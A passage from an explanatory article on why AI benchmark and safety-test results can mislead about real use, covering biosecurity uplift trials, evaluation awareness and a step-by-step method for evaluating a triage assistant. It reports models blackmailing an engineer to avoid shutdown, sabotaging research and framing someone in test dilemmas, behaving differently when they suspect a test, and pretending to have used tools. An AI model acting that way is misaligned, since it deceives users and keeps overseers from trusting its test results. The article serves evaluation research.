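No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, or a comparable trial with skilled participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but its participants also had no laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. Experts in neighbouring fields, for example, could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

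Working scientists also seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with other tasks, although they use it a lot, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The report concerns ordinary research, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could help a skilled person do something dangerous that they could not do alone.

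### Acting on a test score despite the gap

Developers used to be able to take reassurance from low benchmark scores, because a model that knew much less than experts about laboratory problems was unlikely to help a novice much. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can't use the tests to rule out danger. The laboratory trial suggests that a high score doesn't establish danger either.

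Trials of people give better evidence but take much longer. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, and developers launched four leading models while it ran. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, proposes in his article for METR that researchers run such trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. He adds that this works only if a release is reversible. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

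In the meantime, a cautious developer may add safeguards on the strength of a test score alone. In simplified form, safeguards are worth having if:

probability of dangerous uplift × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

If the harm would be 10,000 times as great as the burden of safeguards, for example, safeguards are justified whenever the probability of that harm is above 0.01%. A trial with nine successful participants can't show that the probability is that low. However, safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Partly for this reason, Righetti argues for building them early, because developers need months to make them reliable and can use the experience to block fewer of these questions.

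Anthropic's decisions in 2026 broadly follow this reasoning. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones. The Active Site trial is more relevant to CB-1 because it tested novices on established techniques.

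Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not as reaching the higher CB-2 threshold. It reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Although it also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", as a precaution it gave only vetted users direct access to that model and kept biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general release.

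MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts for its judgements about CB-2. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and matching its confidence to the reliability of its technical advice. These abilities are closer to what a weapons project would need than those the VCT tests, but they are harder to measure consistently across models.

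The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August 2026 that Anthropic had also replaced its fairly simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones.

The cloning task suggests that tests could also miss a sudden increase in danger. One piece of bad advice can ruin a project with several necessary steps, so a new model that corrects the mistake could make success much more likely while its average test score hardly changes.

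## Safety tests and behaviour in deployment

The biology tests measured what a model can do, while other safety tests measure what it tends to do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model faces a fictional dilemma in which it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. If the model rarely blackmails the engineer, the developer would like to conclude that it will rarely do anything similar in real use.

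A model given a dilemma in a safety test might recognise it as a test and behave differently for that reason, which could alter the conduct the test is meant to measure. A MedQA question or a coding task can look like a test too, but a model that already tries to answer correctly has little to change. Training can also create a gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment if it improves behaviour in cases like the test and hardly anywhere else.

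### Noticing a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. A model can detect that a scenario looks like a test, mention this in its answer or written reasoning, and act differently because of it, but these don't always occur together. For example, a model may detect a test without mentioning it, or write that it is probably in a test and then behave exactly as it would with a real user.

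Suppose that a model's misbehaviour depends only on whether it believes it is in a test. The gap then has two factors:

misbehaviour in tests − misbehaviour in deployment = difference in belief × effect of belief

The difference in belief is the share of tests in which the model thinks it is being tested, minus the share of real conversations in which it thinks so. The effect of belief is the model's misbehaviour rate when it thinks it is being tested, minus its rate when it doesn't. For example, a model might suspect a test in 90% of tests and 5% of real conversations, and misbehave 1% of the time when suspicious and 3% otherwise. It would then misbehave in 1.2% of tests and 2.9% of real conversations, so the tests would understate its real misbehaviour rate by 1.7 percentage points (85% × 2 points). If suspicion had no effect on its behaviour, the gap would be zero even if it recognised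 every test.

Conversely, a model may behave worse if it thinks nobody real will be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a security incident and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Most published figures on evaluation awareness measure how often models notice tests or mention them. These figures are evidence about whether models believe they are being tested, but a high figure doesn't establish that a model acted differently.

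### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

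Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

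These scores depend partly on things other than awareness. In one experiment, six models rated how closely real conversations written by each of the six resembled real use, and all of them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 highest. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would account for none.

The wording of the question can matter even more. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of tasks from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same tasks came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a genuine programming problem, but the difference makes it hard to give a single figure for how often GPT-5.4 detects that it is being tested.

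Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### What models say about it

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied one model, GPT-5.2. To measure whether it could recognise tests, they gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. To measure stated awareness, they searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded.

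| What GPT-5.2 was doing | Judged a test when asked | Stated that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 could identify practically every test when asked, but it seldom mentioned being in one except in the tests for scheming. It recognised tests mostly from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. It also mistook some real conversations for tests, but most of these mistakes were understandable, as they often involved people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

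A model that does not mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each model, it found a direction in that activity that separated test questions from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of this separation may reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts. When the same models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test.

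The internal signal also did not reliably predict which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted them better. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models usually mentioned tests more, so the signal can influence what a model says.

Developers can't easily train models to stop saying that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to remove every example that mentioned a test from one stage of a model's safety training. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on.

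The newest models often mention that they may be being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

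The 96% is so high that evaluators can hardly assume the model is unsuspecting. But a model that considers the possibility of a test may reject it, or may accept it and behave as usual. The figure helps to estimate the difference in belief in the formula above, but the effect of belief could still be anything from large to zero.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

To measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the internal features associated with test awareness. According to the FAR.AI talk, the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its ordinary test results were too favourable, although the change may also have disrupted other things the model uses to judge a situation.

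Adding or deleting suspicious remarks in the written reasoning of open-weight models has had much smaller effects on their answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the remarks themselves, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning can leave its test-specific behaviour in place, as Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained coding models to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0% more in test-like settings, and in a smaller model the difference was 65.3%. Because they trained this behaviour deliberately, the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary models.

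Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring how test awareness affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

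Taken at face value, this means awareness affected what Mythos 5.2 did in more than 40% of the audits. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the effect. The model might have refused something it would otherwise have done, or merely added a sentence about the scenario looking artificial. The score also depends on a judge's reading of internal signals. Anthropic would have better evidence if it compared the model's behaviour on the same task when it does and does not suspect the scenario is artificial.

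### Training that fits the test

When developers find misbehaviour in a test, they can train it away on that test without solving the wider problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened at Anthropic after Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the shutdown dilemma.

The researchers think the cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the dilemma, the model used software tools and acted on its own, and the good behaviour it had learned in chats did not fully carry over. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

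The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas, much like those in the test, in which the AI always behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Training on almost three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

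Training on imitation dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered other situations. A developer who looked only at the earlier tests might have missed this. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. It was trained on these dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differed in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

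Kutasov and colleagues wrote training conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives careful advice. The AI faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. Training on these conversations matched the best result from the imitation dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the separate audits.

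The quality of the advice made a large difference. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

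In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Evidently, models can learn different values from the same examples of good behaviour, and their performance on similar examples won't show which values they have learned.

The separate audits are also tests, so better results on them are only indirect evidence about deployment and don't mean that Anthropic has solved the problem. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is from December 2026, seven months after *Teaching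 Claude Why*.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Evaluators can start from real conversations instead of making invented scenarios more convincing. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their version deployment simulation.

Suppose someone planning a holiday with ChatGPT asks it to look up a train fare. The researchers keep the conversation up to that question and replace the old model's answer with one from the new, unreleased model. An automated grader checks the new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as pretending to have used a tool. If 5 in 100,000 new answers pretend to have used a tool, the researchers forecast the same rate for the new model after release. Once it is released, they run the same grader on live conversations and compare the two rates.

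Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of recognisable tests. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of the replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. It stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations. If a model suspects a test about equally often in both, suspicion can't cause much difference between them, even if it affects the model's behaviour. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's, which might look less natural to it.

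Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the live results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

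That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecaster who assumed no change from the previous model would also predict much of this pattern. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted better than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average.

The replays were more useful when the rate did change. With GPT-5.4, it rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replays gave the closer forecast in 8 of them. Across the releases, they also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 changes of this size in disallowed content, such as sexual material. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. But a developer doesn't know before a release which categories will change, so it can't use only the forecasts that are likely to be good.

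The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. Since the model and the users' requests were now the same, the remaining forecast errors had to come from the replay software. The replay software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

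The live system is hardest to copy when testing agents, because their actions change it. Running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

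Good agreement between forecast and outcome is still limited evidence, because the same grader produced both figures. If the grader misses a kind of deception in the replays, it will probably miss it in live traffic too, and the forecast will look accurate.

### Rare events and private conversations

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. That wouldn't help with dangers that arise only from a new model's new capabilities, since nobody will have asked an older model to do those things. Artificial stress tests are still necessary for such cases, even if models recognise them as tests.

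Privacy rules also limit what the replays cover. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects to the models directly. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. If people behave differently in temporary chats, for example because the subject is sensitive, the forecasts may not hold there.

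Outside evaluators usually can't get even this much, because companies generally can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to publish. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Outside evaluators could use such forecasts to spot large differences between models, but the forecasts are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

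## How evaluators can account for the gap

An evaluator with a benchmark score can work through eight steps to predict performance in real use. The desk work comes first because it is cheap and can show that a score is worthless before anyone pays for a trial. A programmer choosing between two coding assistants might stop after the fourth step, while a health service that wants to rely on a tool for patient care should complete all eight.

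In a hypothetical example, nurses at a network of clinics answer patients' calls and decide how urgently each caller needs care. A company offers the network an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes during the call and suggests a level of care. The company advertises a score of 84% on a benchmark of written cases.

### 1. State the claim

For the network to test a claim about the assistant, the claim has to specify who will use the assistant, for which task, and with what result. For example, the claim might be that treatment fails for fewer patients within 14 days when nurses use the assistant on calls from adults than when nurses use the current written protocol. An accuracy of 84% doesn't show what will happen if the network buys the assistant.

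*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, first distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is directly observable, such as whether a patient went to hospital. A construct is an abstract ability, such as clinical reasoning, so the evaluator also has to argue that the test measures it.

Benchmarks often measure vaguely defined abilities. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of concepts that experts define differently. They recommend splitting a broad ability into parts and scoring each separately. The clinics would want one score for recognising emergencies and another for recognising callers who can safely stay at home, because a good average could hide a dangerous weakness in recognising emergencies.

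Evaluators also go wrong by choosing the claim after they have seen the results. If the assistant had no effect, a company that checked 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Writing down the claim and the analysis in advance prevents this. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats such preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations too.

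### 2. List where the test and the use differ

The evaluator can set the conditions of the test beside those of the intended use, as in this table for the clinics.

| | Benchmark | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the case | A doctor, with time to edit | A nurse, during a call |
| Missing facts | None that matter | Whatever the nurse didn't ask |
| System | The model alone | The company's product, with its own instructions |
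| Answer | One of four levels of care | Advice that the nurse can ignore |
| Success | Agreement with an answer key | The patient recovers |

For each row, the evaluator should guess whether the difference raises or lowers the score, and decide whether to change the test or measure the effect later. The table should include small differences too. In the four-format comparison of triage tests, the wording of the case and the form of the answer were enough to change how many emergencies the models seemed to miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which developers adjusted models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. If the company has made its assistant sound friendly, the clinics need results for that version.

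Evaluators sometimes have to choose between a fair comparison and a realistic test. Giving every model the same prompt makes the scores easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to decide how strictly to standardise prompts based on what they want to learn. The clinics want to predict how one product will perform, so they should use that product's own prompt and settings.

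The clinics could also build their own test. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft framework for this in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A custom test can match the clinics' work closely, but it has no published scores for other products, so the clinics would have to test those products themselves.

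It helps to have both the company selling a product and a sceptic list the differences between the benchmark and real use, because people tend to list the differences that suit them. The company will remember the tools that the benchmark left out, while the sceptic will remember the facts that callers forget to mention.

### 3. Check the score

A published score may be wrong even for the kind of task the benchmark tests, and contamination is one reason. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders keep some items private and check whether models have seen the others. NIST has gone further with a programme that tests models on data they could not have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

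The clinics can run a smaller check by writing new cases based on calls from after the model's release. Suppose the assistant scores 84% on the old cases and 70% on the new ones. The 14-point drop could come from contamination, but the new cases might also be harder. If experienced nurses score 90% on the old cases and 85% on the new ones, difficulty could plausibly explain about 5 of the 14 points. The other 9 would need another explanation, such as memorised answers.

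Many auditors look for faulty benchmark questions only among those a model got wrong, since those look suspicious. This inflates the score, because they remove faulty questions that lowered it and keep those that raised it. Checking a random sample of all the questions avoids this bias. Two experts can answer each sampled question without seeing the answer key, and a third can examine the disagreements.

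To check whether format affects the results, evaluators can run the same cases with and without answer options and in a few different wordings, running each version several times. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed asked at least partly for answers in a fixed structure, such as JSON. A model can understand a case and still get the structure wrong, so they recommend testing separately whether it can follow the required structure. If a program or another model grades the answers, people should also grade a representative sample.

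Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting the prompt until the model does well and then reporting the result on the same questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for adjusting the prompt and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. With 200 cases, this would leave around 50 for the final score, and a result of 84% would then have a margin of error of about 10 points. If the clinics don't plan to adjust the prompt, they can use all 200 cases for the final score.

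An evaluator might also compare several benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and that the pattern of agreement should distinguish them from tests of other abilities. This comparison can expose a badly labelled benchmark, but the clinics can't use it to find out whether their nurses will make better decisions, because every score in it comes from a test.

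### 4. Adjust for the mix of tasks

Even a sound score is an average over the benchmark's mix of tasks, which may differ from the mix in use. If the evaluator knows how accurate the system is on each type of task, the correction is simple:

expected performance in use = sum over task types of (share in use × accuracy on that type)

Suppose the assistant is right for 90% of complete notes and 60% of sparse ones, such as "bad headache since Friday". Complete notes make up 80% of the benchmark, which gives the advertised score:

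(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 84%

A week of the clinics' own calls might show that only 30% of the nurses' notes are complete:

(0.3 × 90%) + (0.7 × 60%) = 69%

The change in mix alone lowers expected accuracy by 15 points, although the assistant is no worse at either type of note. A shift this large is realistic, since real requests to coding agents were also sparse far more often than benchmark tasks.

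The calculation assumes that accuracy within each type is the same in the clinics as in the test, which may be false. The benchmark's sparse notes could be complete cases with some sentences deleted, while a nurse's note may be short because the caller was confused or the symptoms were hard to describe. If the assistant were right for only 50% of real sparse notes, the expected accuracy would be 62%. The evaluator can test the assumption on a sample of real notes, with names removed and doctors supplying the correct answers.

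Reweighting also makes the result less certain. If the benchmark has 100 cases, only 20 are sparse, yet those 20 determine most of the reweighted estimate. The margin of error grows from about 7 points around the original 84% to about 15 points around the reweighted 69%. A benchmark with 30 complete and 70 sparse cases would reduce it to about 9 points without any extra cases, so it helps to find out the mix of cases in real use before building the test.

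NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI testing, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The first is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and the second is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error because it allows for chance in which questions the builders picked. Neither figure is adjusted to match the clinics' calls. If a benchmark's notes are mostly complete, so are the notes in the wider population it represents.

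The adjusted figure also helps explain later results. If the assistant is right on 61% of real calls, the total gap is 23 points. The mix of notes accounts for 15 points, and the evaluator can look for the cause of the remaining 8 in the other rows of the table in step 2.

### 5. Test with real users

The nurses may give the assistant too little information, misread its advice or ignore it, and only a test with nurses can measure this. The most useful design measures the performance of the assistant alone, nurses using it and nurses working as usual. Comparing the assistant alone with nurses using it shows how much performance is lost when nurses use it. Comparing the two groups of nurses shows whether buying the assistant would help.

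Working "as usual" has to mean what the nurses do now, including following the protocol, searching the web and asking a colleague. The control group in the Oxford trial, for example, could search the web. A company can make almost any product look good by comparing it with a nurse who has no help.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to assign the assistant by call or by nurse. Assigning it by call needs fewer people, but a nurse who learns something from the assistant in the morning will still know it when taking a call without the assistant that afternoon, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Assigning the assistant by nurse reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Kenyan trial, which assigned the tool by clinician, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have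 it.

Testing with simulated users is a cheap way to find obvious faults before testing with real people. It is a poor substitute for testing with real people, because the simulated patients' results in the Oxford study predicted real people's results badly. Replaying real conversations with a new model is more realistic, but the person in the old conversation can't react to the new reply.

Early user tests often overstate how well a product works because the participants are enthusiastic volunteers and the company's engineers are nearby to help. The clinics should include nurses who didn't ask for the assistant and give them only the training that everyone will get later. They should also record whether each nurse saw the advice and followed it. Otherwise, a disappointing result could mean that the advice was poor or that nobody read it.

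### 6. Measure outcomes in enough people

A test with users can still measure only an intermediate outcome, such as whether other nurses approve of the decision. The clinics made a claim about patients, so they need to count the patients whose treatment fails. In software, the equivalent might be checking whether maintainers accept the code and whether it still works a few months later.

Serious outcomes are usually rare, which makes trials large. Suppose treatment now fails for 2.0% of patients and the clinics would consider a fall to 1.5% worth paying for. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, and they use the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of patients in each group is:

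n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

The trial therefore needs about 21,600 patients in total. Agweyu and colleagues had roughly 4,700 in each group in Kenya. By the same formula, a trial of that size would have only about a 46% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is about the size of the benefit they estimated. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes only about 2,300 patients per group. The required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

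These figures assume that each patient's result is independent of the others. If the trial assigns the assistant by nurse, patients of the same nurse will tend to have similar results, because some nurses are better than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by:

1 + (patients per nurse − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between nurses. With a correlation of 0.01 and 91 patients per nurse, about the average per clinician in Kenya, the sample size would have to be multiplied by 1.9, to about 20,500 patients per group. Adding nurses helps more than adding patients per nurse, because another patient of the same nurse provides less new information.

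Few clinic networks can run a trial this large, but several could run one together. A trial of patients at higher risk would need fewer people. If treatment normally fails for 8% of older callers and the assistant cuts this by the same quarter, to 6%, about 2,550 patients per group would be enough before the correction for nurses, but the result would apply only to older callers. Evaluators could also measure a more common outcome, such as a repeat call within three days, if they have evidence that it is related to recovery. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which outcome best suits a general-purpose tool that can have a small effect on many illnesses.

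If a trial turns out to be too small, evaluators should report the confidence interval and compare it with the smallest effect that would change the decision.

### 7. Monitor after release

A trial covers a limited group of people for a limited period. After it ends, callers' problems change with the seasons, nurses get used to the assistant, and the company updates it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release can't reveal every way a system might fail. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies.

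*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication based on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. It reports broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods. Who should do the monitoring, and how often, is still unsettled.

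Complaints are a weak basis for monitoring because a caller who gets false reassurance may not know that anything went wrong. The clinics could instead have clinicians review a random sample of calls each month without knowing what the assistant advised. The clinics could also check hospital records for callers whom a nurse told to stay at home.

With 2,000 calls a month and a failure rate of 2%, the clinics should expect about 40 failures a month, but chance alone would often produce anything from 28 to 52. If the true rate rose to 2.5%, the average would be 50, so the change could easily go unnoticed in a single month. The clinics should decide in advance what pattern, such as several high months in a row, will make them investigate or switch the assistant off, because people who have come to depend on a tool find it easy to explain away one bad month.

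### 8. Report only what was tested

No single study can support a claim as broad as "AI improves triage". A report on the clinics' trial should specify the product and version, the dates, the nurses and their training, the patients excluded, the usual alternative and the outcome. It should also distinguish the company's benchmark results from the clinics' own.

Evaluators can report the steps separately so readers can see where each figure comes from. In the example, the assistant scored 84% on the benchmark. Its expected accuracy on the clinics' mix of notes was 69%, plus or minus about 15 points. If the trial found no clear effect on patients, the report should give the range of effects that remain possible.

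Only 31.2% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared results with a more realistic setting, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Their eight recommendations come with a checklist, which they suggest authors publish as an appendix with a reason for every item they skipped. The recommendations are to:

- define the ability;
- measure nothing else along with it;
- choose representative tasks;
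- explain the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- use proper statistics;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the benchmark's validity.

They apply the checklist to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for measuring how well models solve such problems. They are more doubtful about using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general.

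The International Network also recommends keeping full records of what each model received and wrote, and reporting any sign that it recognised the test. Readers can then judge how far to trust the result if many transcripts contain such signs.

### Which guidance is binding

Most guidance on the gap is non-binding. Bean and colleagues' checklist has no legal force, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft of voluntary practices that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

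The International Network's July 2026 guidance, which builds on that draft, concentrates on automated tests. It covers neither the interpretation of results nor studies of how much AI helps people. Evaluators therefore have detailed official advice for steps 1 to 4 and much less for later steps.

Medical researchers have more experience with studies of tools in real use. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers how to report early, small studies in which clinicians use an AI tool with real patients. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how often users agreed with the tool, any errors or harm, and any changes to the system during the study. Following the guideline is voluntary, although a journal can require it for publication.

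Some rules for medical products are binding. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of medical devices, including software with a medical purpose, to support their claims with a clinical evaluation and to monitor their products after sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools as medical devices, but federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the reasons for its advice. The nurses' assistant could therefore face different requirements in Europe and the United States. A general chatbot might avoid both sets of rules if its developer doesn't offer it for medical purposes, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

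The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to monitor them after sale, as Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* explains. The start date depends on the type of system. The article also notes that providers have no agreed metrics or standard process for this monitoring.

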